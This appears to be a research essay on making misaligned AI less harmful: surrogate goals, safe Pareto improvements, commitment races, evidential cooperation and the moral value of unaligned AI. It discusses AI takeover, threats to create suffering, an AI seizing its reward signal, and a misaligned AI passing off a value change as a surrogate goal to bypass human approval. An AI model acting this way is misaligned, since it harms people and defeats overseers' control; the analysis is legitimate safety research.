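Even agents without spite may carry out threats, because each may expect the other to back down. A surrogate goal makes carried-out threats less harmful. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob makes his AI bargaining agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to drive Bob out of the market, but if he refuses and she carries it out, his business is unharmed.

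The same method works in the galaxy example. The threatener gains 10 points if the target gives in and loses 2 if it carries out its threat. The target loses 10 points if it gives in and 100 if the suffering occurs. Suppose the target gives in 70% of the time and acquires a surrogate goal of preventing certain useless metal spheres, which it minds exactly as much as the suffering. The threatener can make the spheres, and would also lose 2 points by doing so.

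| | Threat to create suffering | Threat to make spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's expected payoff | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 |
| Target's expected loss by its original values | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

The surrogate goal removes 30 of the 37 points of expected loss. The other 7 remain because the target hands over galaxies as often as before. A surrogate goal therefore does not prevent extortion, and an aggressive agent can still gain resources from it.

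Since the threatener expects 6.4 points either way, it has no reason to prefer threatening to make the spheres. The target can give it a reason by being just as willing to give in when carrying out the threat would lose the threatener fewer points. If making the spheres loses it 1 point instead of 2, threatening to make them is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 points. Another option, which Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, is to make the target less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. But if a threatener overlooked the surrogate goal, the target would then be less likely to give in, and the original harm would become more likely.

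The sphere example comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the original proposal for surrogate goals. Alice starts to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Such spheres do not normally occur, so the new goal does not distract her from her other projects. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the sphere's size, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes threatens a bigger sphere instead of also threatening Alice's life. The new goal should also be unrelated to the old one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could attack both goals at once by threatening to kill her.

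Baumann also wants a surrogate goal to leave threats as attractive as they were before. Alice would lose more resources to extortion if it made them more attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners would have a reason to punish her for adopting it by harming what she originally valued. This balance is hard to keep because the costs of carrying out threats change. For example, better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap while other threats stay as expensive as before.

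A threatener also has to find the surrogate goal credible. Suppose it thinks the target would give in to a threat of spheres only 60% of the time. Even if the threatener would lose only 1 point by making the spheres, that threat is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 points, so it goes back to threatening suffering. The target is then no worse off than it would be without a surrogate goal, provided the target still responds to threats of suffering as before. Pretending to have a surrogate goal would be risky, because a threatener that saw through the pretense would also go back to threatening suffering.

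In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann writes that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with keeping it from interfering with the AI's original goals. People usually learn what an agent cares about by watching what it does. An AI that spends nothing on preventing spheres therefore gives others no evidence that it minds them, but any resources it did spend on this would be wasted. Baumann hopes that designers can make the goals of advanced AIs visible to everyone, so that the AIs do not have to prove them by their actions.

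The two sides may also know different things about how much the threatener would lose from each threat or how much harm it would do. Baumann's remedy is to make the surrogate more attractive to threaten, though the target loses some bargaining power. Suppose the threatener always underestimates by 10 percentage points how often the target gives in to threats against the surrogate, and loses 1 point by making the spheres. If the target gives in to these threats 80% of the time, the threatener estimates 70% and prefers them. The target then expects to lose 8 points instead of 7, which is still much less than 37.

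The AI must also keep its surrogate goal. Once it cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them to threaten it. Baumann suggests that the AI could care about keeping its current goals, but says it is unclear how to do this without blocking useful changes. Another difficulty arises when many agents adopt different surrogate goals. If each member of Alice's family does this, Bob can still pressure them all at once by threatening Alice's life, but a threat to make one sphere affects only one of them.

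### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it. If both representatives send armies to demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

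The parliaments can instruct their representatives to send the countries' leaders without their armies, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The table shows the parliaments' actual payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 with armies; 1, 1 with leaders | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

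The representatives still see the same payoffs, including −3 each if both demand, so they should make the same choices. But a clash now gives each parliament 1 point instead of −3. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, the chance of a clash is 1 in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know how often clashes happen, because the change cannot hurt them either way.

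This argument works only if the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. They may not do so if they remember that a clash of leaders is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues raise this concern about language models and have tested several ways to avoid the problem. A model might be less willing to give in if it knows that a threat is aimed at a surrogate. The parliaments' instructions must also be binding, visible and conditional on each other. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against Aliceland when Aliceland had kept its own at home.

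In some games, only one player has to change its instructions, as when a target adopts a surrogate goal and a self-interested threatener responds to it. Agents can also replace the conflict with something less destructive. Red and Blue could hold a lottery for all hundred galaxies, with each side having the same chance of winning as in a war. Each would then expect to get 50 galaxies on average instead of 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on SPIs also suggests that agents could agree to honor the result of a simulated war. A lottery seems less likely to cause suffering, since a detailed simulation might contain minds that suffer.

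### Whether agents would agree to an SPI

All parties may be better off if they adopt an SPI together, yet each may refuse because it fears that the others will bargain harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for agents that act through computer programs and can read one another's code. A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if all the programs followed their usual strategies. If the result would be a conflict, it proposes an outcome that is better for everyone, and the programs carry it out if their proposals match.

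In one of their examples, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first person 3 points and the second person 1, while slot 2 gives the first person 1 point and the second person 3. Slot 3 gives each of them 1 point, and both get nothing if they do not meet. If each assistant insists on the slot its client prefers, there is no meeting. Assistants that renegotiate could then fall back on slot 3. An assistant loses no bargaining power by agreeing to this, because the other side gets only 1 point from slot 3, no more than it would have got by giving in completely.

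The choice of fallback could start a new dispute, since each side may prefer a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how agents can avoid much of this problem by proposing sets of acceptable outcomes instead of single ones. Under certain assumptions, no agent has a reason to refuse a fallback that gives everyone at least the worst payoff they could get from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. In the example, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and each person's worst payoff from them is 1 point, which both people also get from slot 3. The agents may still fail to do better than this minimum.

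The main assumption is that an agent does not expect others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This assumption would fail if others bargained harder against any agent known to use SPIs, whatever the details of its program. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) agenda mentions this possibility. It also mentions that one of the published algorithms is flawed because it offers the fallback even to a counterpart that has become more aggressive. A fix appears straightforward, but CLR has not yet confirmed that it works. The results also require agents to check how another program would have behaved in situations that never arose.

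Some of the proposed SPIs would need less inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach others can detect by observing the game. One such commitment is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Aliceland would notice if Bobbesia broke a promise not to send an army, even if Aliceland could not read Bobbesia's instructions to its representative. CLR suggests that a surrogate goal might also be easier to check, because others would need to verify only that the AI's goals had changed and that it was free to act on them.

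SPIs can lead agents to demand more. Suppose two AIs would each demand 50% of a resource if failing to agree meant war. Because they expect an SPI to make failure harmless, each demands 60%, and they miss an agreement they would otherwise have reached. If one of them then meets an AI that does not use SPIs, its higher demand could cause a real war. To avoid this, some researchers want an AI to make the demands it would have made if it had known the other side would not use SPIs. CLR considers it an open question whether others would insist on this condition.

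Reducing suffering is a direct reason to favour SPIs for handling threats, since they could prevent the suffering even after bargaining has failed. But the benefit depends on which AI the developers are influencing. A surrogate goal protects whatever its owner values, so a misaligned AI that wants staples would use one to protect its staples. SPIs prevent suffering when an agent that cares about suffering has the surrogate goal and the misaligned AI is willing to threaten the surrogate instead. Developers who want to shape a misaligned AI should therefore make it ready to recognize other agents' surrogate goals and accept the SPIs they propose.

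ECL also favours SPIs, because they help agents with very different values without requiring anyone to decide which values are best or what division is fair. But the gains can be unequal. In the galaxy example, the target gains 30 points and the threatener almost nothing. The target's gain counts fully as a benefit to distant values if the target is an alien civilization. ECL gives a weaker reason to help a misaligned AI from Earth, since our choices are probably weaker evidence about what such AIs do.

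### Avoidance of premature commitments

An AI that binds itself too early may lose the chance to use any of these methods. CLR describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Suppose the AI that commits first gets 60 units and the other accepts 40. If both commit before either sees the other's commitment, they fight and get 10 each. They could also agree to divide the resource equally and get 50 each.

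Suppose next that each AI chooses a random moment in the next ten days to commit, unless it has already seen the other commit, and that verification takes one day. The chance that both commit is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Each then expects 0.81 × 50 + 0.19 × 10 = 42.4 units, less than from an equal division. But this is a commitment race, in which each can improve its chance of getting 60 units by committing sooner. If both commit on the first day, neither sees the other's commitment in time, so the chance of war rises from 19% to 100% and both end up with 10 units.

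An AI might refuse to promise that it will withdraw its demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda explains that others could exploit such a promise by making high demands and waiting for the AI to withdraw. Each AI may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, even though both would be safer if neither made one.

People today can influence early decisions more than later ones because they build the first advanced AIs, which will help to design their successors. Suppose each generation of AI passes a disposition on to the next with probability 70%. After five handovers, the chance that the disposition has survived is only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. But if the first AI decides whether to bind all its successors to a harsh demand, developers need to influence only that AI. If its disposition stops it from binding them, better options could stay open even if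 later AIs lose that disposition.

Developers could also rule out these options by accident. In an example from CLR's agenda, developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. A war then kills all humans, and the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve it. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. Such an exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned AI might describe some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

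An AI may also need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has the surrogate goal has something to lose when it decides how much to demand. If it sets its demands first, it can ask for more because it knows that later threats won't harm what it values now. Others who foresee this may refuse to threaten the surrogate goal. An AI that puts off every commitment could therefore miss the best time to adopt a surrogate goal and make conflict less harmful.

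Someone worried about suffering has a strong reason to prevent commitment races, since they can end in suffering that neither side wanted. Under ECL, an AI should also not rule out cooperation before it has thought carefully about distant agents. Oesterheld prefers to let an AI work out for itself whether and how to cooperate, which requires that the AI still be free to act on its conclusions.

Forethought also warns that agents who reason about others they cannot contact might learn too much. If an AI would give in as soon as it learned of a harsh demand, distant agents have a reason to make one. If AI progress suddenly sped up, we could quickly learn much more about distant civilizations before anyone had worked out which facts are safe to learn. People who take acausal influence seriously therefore have a further reason for caution, since the AI could make a harmful early decision merely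 by investigating the wrong question.

This disposition could backfire mainly because a patient AI may lose to a hasty one. In the example, an AI that waits while its rival commits gets 40 units instead of 50. Humans would bear that 10-unit loss if the AI were aligned with them, though it is smaller than the 40 units each side loses if both commit. CLR also warns that efforts to discourage rash commitments could delay useful ones, including those that support SPIs. A better aim is to make AIs that avoid irreversible demands but can still make commitments that leave room for a later improvement.

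### How far the agreement goes

The table below compares how directly each reason supports these dispositions. The ratings are rough judgments, and those for ECL assume that *b/a* is about one third, as Finnveden guesses.

| Disposition | Support from reducing suffering risks | Support from ECL | Main way it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of spite | Strong: it removes a motive to create suffering and to carry out threats | Strong: almost any civilization benefits | An aligned AI gets worse terms |
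| Willingness to compromise | Moderate: it prevents wars but may encourage threats | Strong: it makes agreements possible between very different agents | Others exploit the AI |
| Surrogate goals and other SPIs | Strong if a target cares about suffering and threateners cooperate; otherwise weak | Moderate: nobody loses, but one side may get most of the gain | Agents demand more because failure seems harmless |
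| Avoidance of premature commitments | Strong: it makes incompatible threats and demands less likely | Moderate: it leaves the AI free to cooperate later | A rival commits first |

Two people can support the same work and still disagree about whom it should help. Suppose Dana rejects ECL and cares only about reducing suffering, while Eli accepts ECL and cares about art and science everywhere. Both want developers to stop ranking AIs by relative score. Dana hopes to protect minds that an AI might otherwise create to hurt them, while Eli hopes to help distant civilizations get more of what they want because he expects agents like him elsewhere to do the same for his values.

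Dana and Eli would disagree if they had to choose which encounters to prepare an AI for. Preventing a war with aliens who cannot suffer and do not care about suffering could matter a great deal to Eli, but it would matter little to Dana unless the war caused suffering as a side effect. Dana would prioritize the case of an AI that might threaten a compassionate opponent on Earth. Eli would have less reason to choose that case unless distant civilizations also cared about the suffering it could cause.

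Dana and Eli may also disagree about how much effort the work deserves. In the running example, alignment fails with probability 20%, and the disposition then lasts with probability 5%. If it lasts, it halves a 1% risk of an outcome that Dana rates at −10,000 points, which is a gain of 50 points. Work on spite is therefore worth 0.20 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5 points to her. For Eli, the gain is a 5-point benefit to distant civilizations, so the work is worth 0.20 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.05 points before ECL and about 0.125 after it, with Finnveden's multiplier of 2.5. If the same effort could instead cut the probability of misalignment by 0.2 percentage points, it would be worth 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 points to Eli, so he should work on alignment. He would prefer to work on spite only if *b/a* were above about 0.65.

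Even if Dana agreed that an aligned future was worth 100 points and believed that alignment removed the whole 1% risk, the alignment work would be worth 0.2 + 0.002 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 0.4 points to her. The work on spite is worth 0.5, so she should choose that. Both could sign a statement calling for less spiteful AI, but only Dana would have a reason to spend her next year working towards it.

How much effort SPIs deserve also depends on whether AIs would use them without our help. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) accepts in its agenda that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default. If they would do so in 80% of the cases where it matters, work on SPIs could make a difference in at most the remaining 20%. CLR still considers the work promising because the stakes are so high. Someone who gives less weight to the worst outcomes could accept the same estimate and decide to work on something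 else.

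## Where the two reasons favour different dispositions

Dana, who cares only about reducing suffering, and Eli, who accepts ECL, could both support work to prevent spite in AI. They would find it harder to agree on how a misaligned AI should reason about distant agents, how many resources it should want, and how human its values should be. They would also disagree about whether it matters that the AI gets what it wants.

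### Acausal reasoning

Forethought lists the use of evidential decision theory among the properties that could make a misaligned AI more cooperative, because an AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to practice evidential cooperation in large worlds. Eli would welcome an AI that uses evidential decision theory, but Dana would worry that an AI that thinks about distant agents might also threaten them.

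Suppose a misaligned AI wants staples and infers that a compassionate civilization exists far beyond its reach. It cannot send a demand, but it may expect the civilization to predict what it will do. It could adopt a policy of creating suffering in its own galaxies unless the civilization makes staples. Under CDT the policy is pointless, because nothing the AI does can cause the civilization to make staples. Under EDT the policy could be worthwhile if adopting it were strong enough evidence that the civilization would comply. An aligned AI that cares about suffering could be the target of such a threat, and it too would be safer if it ignored what it could not causally affect.

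An AI can practice ECL without bargaining in this way. ECL requires only that similar agents tend to choose alike, while a distant threat works only if the target predicts the threatener's policy and responds to it. ECL also provides a reason not to make threats. In the earlier galaxy example, a threat that succeeded 20% of the time gained the threatener 0.4 points on average, while the target lost an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82 points. An AI that could become a target should therefore not make a threat if doing so raises its own chance of being threatened by a similar AI by half a percentage point, because the expected loss of 0.005 × 82 = 0.41 points exceeds the 0.4-point gain.

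Rash commitments are uncooperative too, so Finnveden thinks ECL could plausibly discourage them, which would be a reason to spread knowledge of ECL. He also accepts that careless thinking about these topics could make such commitments more likely.

The protection is weakest if DiGiovanni is right that agents' choices correlate mainly with those of agents who share their values. The staple AI could then infer little from its own threat about what AIs with other goals will do to it, so ECL would not deter it. But a distant civilization might be able to predict the staple AI's policy, and the threat could still work.

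Acausal reasoning also makes it matter when an AI learns things. Under EDT, an agent can influence only what it does not yet know. If Anna sees her near-copy's choice before she makes her own, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, and she does better by defecting. An AI that learned too much about distant civilizations could lose its reason to cooperate with them in the same way. Finnveden suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and humans are more competent. Nguyen has suggested almost the opposite: telling AIs about ECL early, so that they do not weaken their correlation with other agents. Nguyen acknowledges that this loss of correlation might be negligible or might not occur, so the case for telling them early is not strong.

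Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory (an alternative to EDT and CDT), objects to choosing a decision theory for an AI at all. His objection applies to the obvious way to make future AIs practice ECL, which is to give them a theory that recommends it. Decision theory has many open problems, and Dai does not expect researchers to solve them in time. He would be uncomfortable letting an AI use a theory chosen by humans for a decision as consequential as whether and how to practice ECL. He would prefer to make AIs competent at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they make such decisions.

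In reply, Nguyen agrees with much of this and admits that a lack of exciting ideas is one reason for not working on the problem full-time. Nguyen adds that an AI may acquire a decision theory by accident, because different training processes may reward different ways of deciding. Researchers could test how models' views on decision theory change with circumstances, and whether their competence in the subject grows with their other abilities. They could then try to remove accidental influences. Nguyen also suggests that people may be more confident about the right answer to a particular problem than about a whole theory. Developers could, for example, teach an AI to cooperate with a near-copy of itself without telling it which theory justifies this.

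The reply shows that developers cannot stay neutral by leaving decision theory alone. An AI that starts with CDT would judge a switch to EDT by what the switch causes, and cooperation with civilizations beyond its reach causes nothing it wants. It could understand every argument for EDT and still see no reason to switch. But Dai's main point still holds, because people who do not know which theory is right could also easily teach an AI the wrong answers to particular problems.

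Dana could support Dai's approach if it came with training against irreversible commitments. Whether she should support ECL itself depends on how much it would reduce the risk of an s-risk from ordinary conflict and how much risk it would add from threats against distant civilizations. Nobody knows either number. Suppose that a misaligned AI has a 1% chance of causing an s-risk through ordinary conflict, and that practicing ECL would lower this chance by a third by making the AI more cooperative. Dana should then want the AI to practice ECL only if this adds less than a third of a percentage point of equally bad risk from those threats. Eli could accept a larger added risk because he also counts the benefits to distant civilizations.

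### Returns to resources

An AI has diminishing returns to resources if each additional galaxy adds less to its goals than the one before, which gives it less reason to gamble. Suppose a war over a hundred galaxies between Red and Blue, the equally strong AIs from earlier examples, would leave the winner with 80 and the loser with none. Each AI expects 40 galaxies on average from war, so if it values *g* galaxies at *g*, both accept any division from 40–60 to 60–40. If each values *g* galaxies at √*g* instead, war is worth ½ × √80 ≈ 4.47, the same as 20 galaxies for certain, so both accept any division from 20–80 to 80–20.

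Forethought lists diminishing returns among the properties that could improve a misaligned AI's dealings with others, and Nguyen suggests them as a way to make such an AI more interested in ECL. An AI that wants little may also have less reason to seize power, because humans can give it what it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy an AI's easily satisfied desires, so that it might then concentrate on genuinely helping with safety work that is hard to check. This is a fallback, and the first line of defense is to avoid giving an AI unintended motivations.

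Gloor sees a danger in goals that are very easy to satisfy. He compares a paperclip maximizer, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. A maximizer that uses a galaxy for research gives up the paperclips it could have made there, but the protector gives up nothing. It therefore has a reason to run any computation that makes its paperclip even slightly safer. It might simulate countless alien species to learn who could attack, and the simulated creatures might suffer. Gloor credits Carl Shulman with drawing attention to this idea.

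Gloor applies the same argument to AIs that care only about their own reward signal. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding what it does, so an AI might learn to take control of the signal and set it to the maximum. Such an AI would still want to colonize other galaxies for protection and research, but like the paperclip protector, it would have almost no other use for them. Gloor therefore thought safety work on reinforcement learning could be especially valuable.

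Some illustrative numbers show how the two considerations compare. Suppose that a maximizer and a protector each control a hundred galaxies. The maximizer uses 2 of them for side computations and has a 1% chance of causing an s-risk through conflict. The protector uses 50 for side computations, but because it compromises easily, its chance of causing an s-risk through conflict is only 0.1%. Dana rates the s-risk at −10,000 points. If each galaxy of side computations contains *s* points of suffering, the expected suffering is

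*maximizer: 2s + 0.01 × 10,000 = 2s + 100*

*protector: 50s + 0.001 × 10,000 = 50s + 10*

| Suffering per galaxy of side computations (*s*) | Expected suffering with the maximizer | Expected suffering with the protector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 102 | 60 |
| 1.875 | 103.75 | 103.75 |
| 5 | 110 | 260 |

Dana should prefer the protector if *s* is below 90/48 = 1.875, because it avoids conflict, and the maximizer if *s* is above that, because it leaves less room for side computations. If the protector's chance of causing an s-risk through conflict were 0.9% instead of 0.1%, this threshold would fall to 10/48 ≈ 0.2. Nobody knows the true value of *s*, partly because nobody knows which computations can suffer.

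The comparison so far assumes that both AIs have already taken over. If the protector is less likely to try, Dana should count that too. Suppose *s* is 5 and the maximizer has a 20% chance of taking over. It then causes 0.20 × 110 = 22 points of expected suffering. The protector causes less expected suffering only if its chance of taking over is below 22/260, or about 8.5%.

Eli considers the s-risk a hundredth as bad as Dana does. If he also gives side computations a hundredth as much weight, he counts the suffering at *s* = 5 as a loss of 1.1 points with the maximizer and 2.6 with the protector. He should still prefer the protector if its willingness to compromise benefits distant civilizations by more than 1.5 points, after he applies the weight ECL gives them.

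Gloor concedes in a footnote that protectors may be easier to compromise with, and so might pursue another agent's ambitious goal in exchange for benefits. Suppose the protector gives 45 of its 50 spare galaxies to a paperclip maximizer in return for help with defense, and the maximizer uses 2% of these for side computations. The total used for side computations falls from 50 galaxies to 5 + 0.9 = 5.9, and the ranking flips only when *s* is about 23. Such a trade would remove most of the conflict between Gloor's warning and the case for diminishing returns.

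However, this requires a trading partner nearby. If the protector meets nobody, only ECL could give it a reason to use its spare galaxies for someone else, and ECL gives no such reason to an AI without universe-wide values. An AI that needs few resources locally but also cares somewhat about what happens everywhere would suit Eli better.

Developers could try to address Dana's concern in a different way, by giving the protector a slight preference for leaving resources unused. It runs endless computations because it gives up nothing by running them. Once its paperclip was almost perfectly safe, even a slight preference would outweigh the benefit of another simulation. Gloor's less ambitious backup goal might need the same addition, because without it the backup could be one of the easily satisfied goals he warns against.

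### Partly human values

If an AI cannot be fully aligned, one might hope that it will at least share some human values and use the galaxies it takes over to do some good. This would also benefit distant civilizations that share those values. For example, an AI that promoted pleasure might benefit many of them.

Forethought is somewhat skeptical of this approach. Human values seem complex, and anyone who knew how to give an AI a significant fraction of them could probably also make it corrigible or otherwise safe. It may be more realistic to give an AI a wish for humans to get what they want, because the AI could ask them and would not need a full description of their values. Forethought also suggests that an AI with a sense of justice might treat humans better if humans had treated digital minds well. But a human-like sense of justice could also include a desire for revenge, and Dana would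 not want to risk that.

She worries more about a near miss, which an AI that does not care about minds at all would have no reason to produce. Gloor expects an AI modeled on the human brain to be more likely to have human-like values, which he says brings the possibility of bad values or near misses. He proposes comparing methods of giving an AI values by how bad the result would be if each failed. Such methods include writing the goal down explicitly and specifying a procedure for working out what people would want. The method most likely to succeed may not be the one whose failure would do the least harm.

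Suppose that trying to give a misaligned AI partly human values has a 50% chance of improving the outcome by 10 points and a 1% chance of producing a near miss. The expected benefit is 5 points. Eli rates a near miss at −100, so he subtracts 1 point and expects a net gain of 4. If Dana rates it at −10,000, she subtracts 100 points and opposes the attempt, even if she counts the whole benefit. The attempt is worthwhile only for someone who rates a near miss above −500.

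Threats to cause suffering can also influence a compassionate AI, but not a misaligned AI that is indifferent to suffering. Some people even argue that almost all s-risks arise because some civilizations hate suffering, but it seems just as plausible that these civilizations reduce total suffering, since they also prevent it.

A weak concern might be safer than a strong one. If the target in the galaxy example cared a hundredth as much, it might give up only 0.1 points' worth of galaxies instead of 10. The threatener loses 2 points if it carries out its threat, so even if the target gave in nine times out of ten, the threatener could expect 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.11 points, and the threat would not be worth making. A threat that loses the threatener less might still be worth making, but it would probably involve less suffering. The same weak concern could be enough for the AI to spare humanity,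 since it would give up so little by leaving humans a solar system.

The effect of a weak concern also depends on what else the AI wants. A maximizer that cares slightly about human-like minds might devote one galaxy in a hundred to them, which limits the damage from a near miss. A paperclip protector with the same concern might devote every spare galaxy to them, because it has no other use for those galaxies. Developers who aim for both easily satisfied goals and a little compassion could therefore create a much larger near miss than if they aimed for only one.

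### The AI's success by its own lights

Someone who wants only to reduce suffering has no reason to value a staple-making AI's success for its own sake, though she may want the AI to suffer less if it can suffer. Someone who accepts ECL might count that success as a gain if distant AIs share the goal and their choices correlate with ours. To empower such AIs, Forethought suggests either giving a misaligned AI values closer to those of distant AIs that practice ECL or making it more competent by their standards.

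Suppose a change in training makes the AI better at its task, which is worth 20 units by its own standards. The change also makes the AI expand faster and create more suffering, which Eli counts as a loss of 1 point. He should favour the change if he gives the AI's values a weight above 1/20, while Dana should oppose it whatever weight she gives them. In practice, Eli would rarely know which changes distant AIs would welcome.

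The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a good successor in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, an essay that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* dates to 2018. An AI is a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 points and extinction 0, a good successor has to be worth at least 90.

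Christiano separates this from the question of whether an AI deserves moral concern. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still have goals that people should not want it to achieve. He worries that people will confuse the two, especially since developers will be able to optimize AIs to win sympathy. He thinks comparing AI descendants to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to children, which their supporters often do. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe in pursuit of something like profit might create nothing of value.

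He nevertheless argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, using a scheme he himself calls implausible. In this scheme, people simulate the evolution of life until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than their own, then show that civilization the real world and hand over control. If every civilization did this instead of risking misalignment, each would give up its own world and receive another, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction.

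Uncooperative civilizations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world while keeping the old one. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilization and handing over control only if it would do the same for others. If one in ten passes, people need about ten attempts to find a suitable successor. He thinks this could make sense even to someone who follows CDT, because people might be inside such a simulation themselves. If they are, being willing to hand over control could cause the simulators to let them out.

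The last step also weakens the earlier case for CDT. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation run by a threatener may believe that its choices can cause the threatener to punish it. CDT would therefore only partly protect against threats from agents the AI cannot see.

One critic objected that people could not fully simulate a civilization that was itself running simulations as large as theirs. People would have to predict the civilization's behaviour in a situation they could not reproduce, which might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that people who could rerun evolution could test many individuals and groups under different conditions, and could recruit some of the simulated aliens to explain how their civilization makes decisions. His reply makes the test seem less hopeless, but a civilization that suspected a test could still pretend to be cooperative.

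Carried out literally, the scheme would be terrible by the standards of someone focused on reducing suffering. It requires people to run the same kind of simulations that Gloor feared a misaligned AI might run, and ten attempts could mean simulating ten evolutionary histories of predators, parasites and famine. The reply is that the scheme is a thought experiment, and its lesson is that an AI that would treat others well if the positions were reversed is a better successor than one that would not. Developers could look for that disposition without simulating anyone's evolution.

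Christiano guesses that unaligned AI's own flourishing could recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment. He adds that further thought might lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. In the running example, a 25% recovery would raise the value of a future under a misaligned AI from 0 to 25 points, still far below the 90 needed for a good successor. Regardless of the estimate, he strongly prefers building aligned AI, because people could then keep their options open while they think further about what is valuable.

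*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that low estimates of this value often come from a stereotype, in which an unaligned AI resembles a paperclip maximizer or has random, alien preferences. If the stereotype is wrong, the AI's success might be worth more to Eli. Dana would be reassured only if the AI also created little suffering, and more humanlike values could increase the risk of a near miss. Replying to Christiano, a co-author of *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* said that an unaligned AI would be acceptable if it did not create a lot more suffering, which is much closer to Dana's standard. An AI that made staples forever in an otherwise lifeless universe could meet that standard, but it would fall far short of Christiano's standard for a good successor.

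### What changes in people's priorities

If a misaligned AI's success has some value, preventing a takeover becomes less urgent, though probably by less than half, since Finnveden doubts that a random AI's values deserve more than half the weight of our own. Suppose a misaligned AI achieves as much by its standards as an aligned AI would by ours. With a weight of one half, a takeover loses 50 points instead of 100. But this lower loss applies only to AIs with universe-wide values that distant AIs sympathetic to ECL would endorse. If 40% of misaligned AIs are like this, a takeover loses 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 80 points on average. Cutting the probability of misalignment by one percentage point would then be worth 0.8 points instead of 1, still more than six times the 0.125 points that shaping was worth with Finnveden's multiplier.

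ECL also makes it slightly less urgent to prevent extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens could colonize some of the space that humans would have used. Finnveden once estimated that if humans didn't colonize the space they could reach before aliens, about a third of it would stay empty. If there is also only a one-third chance that intelligence would fail to evolve again on Earth, the expected share that nobody would use is ⅓ × ⅓, or about a tenth. Someone who went from caring nothing about aliens to valuing their success as much as ours would therefore consider extinction up to ten times less bad. If they valued aliens' success half as much as ours, the loss would still be 1 − ½ × 8/9 ≈ 56% of what it was. Because ECL lowers both priorities, it changes the choice between them less than it changes either one alone.

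The change could be larger if many agents dislike suffering while few share any particular picture of a good future. Finnveden mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who prefers that beings not feel pain but says the happiness he values is more complicated. If human ideals depend on many accidents of history, aliens are unlikely to share them. In Finnveden's earlier example, ten times as many agents and half the correlation made work against suffering five times as important relative to work on a good future.

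Suppose a person could contribute either 10 units to her picture of a good future or 3 units of reduced suffering, and valued these equally per unit before considering ECL. With the factor of five, the 3 units count as 15, so she should work against suffering. She should work towards her good future instead if the correlation is less than a third as strong, rather than half as strong, since 3 × 10 × ⅓ = 10. If it is less than a tenth as strong, ECL makes work against suffering less important relative to work on her good future than it was before.

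DiGiovanni's model of decision-making makes a low figure plausible, because agents who share only her dislike of suffering may have much less in common with her than those who also share her ideals. Finnveden says he has thought least about this implication of ECL. The comparison must also weigh agents by their power, since a thousand powerless civilizations that hate suffering could do less for her than one that controls many galaxies.

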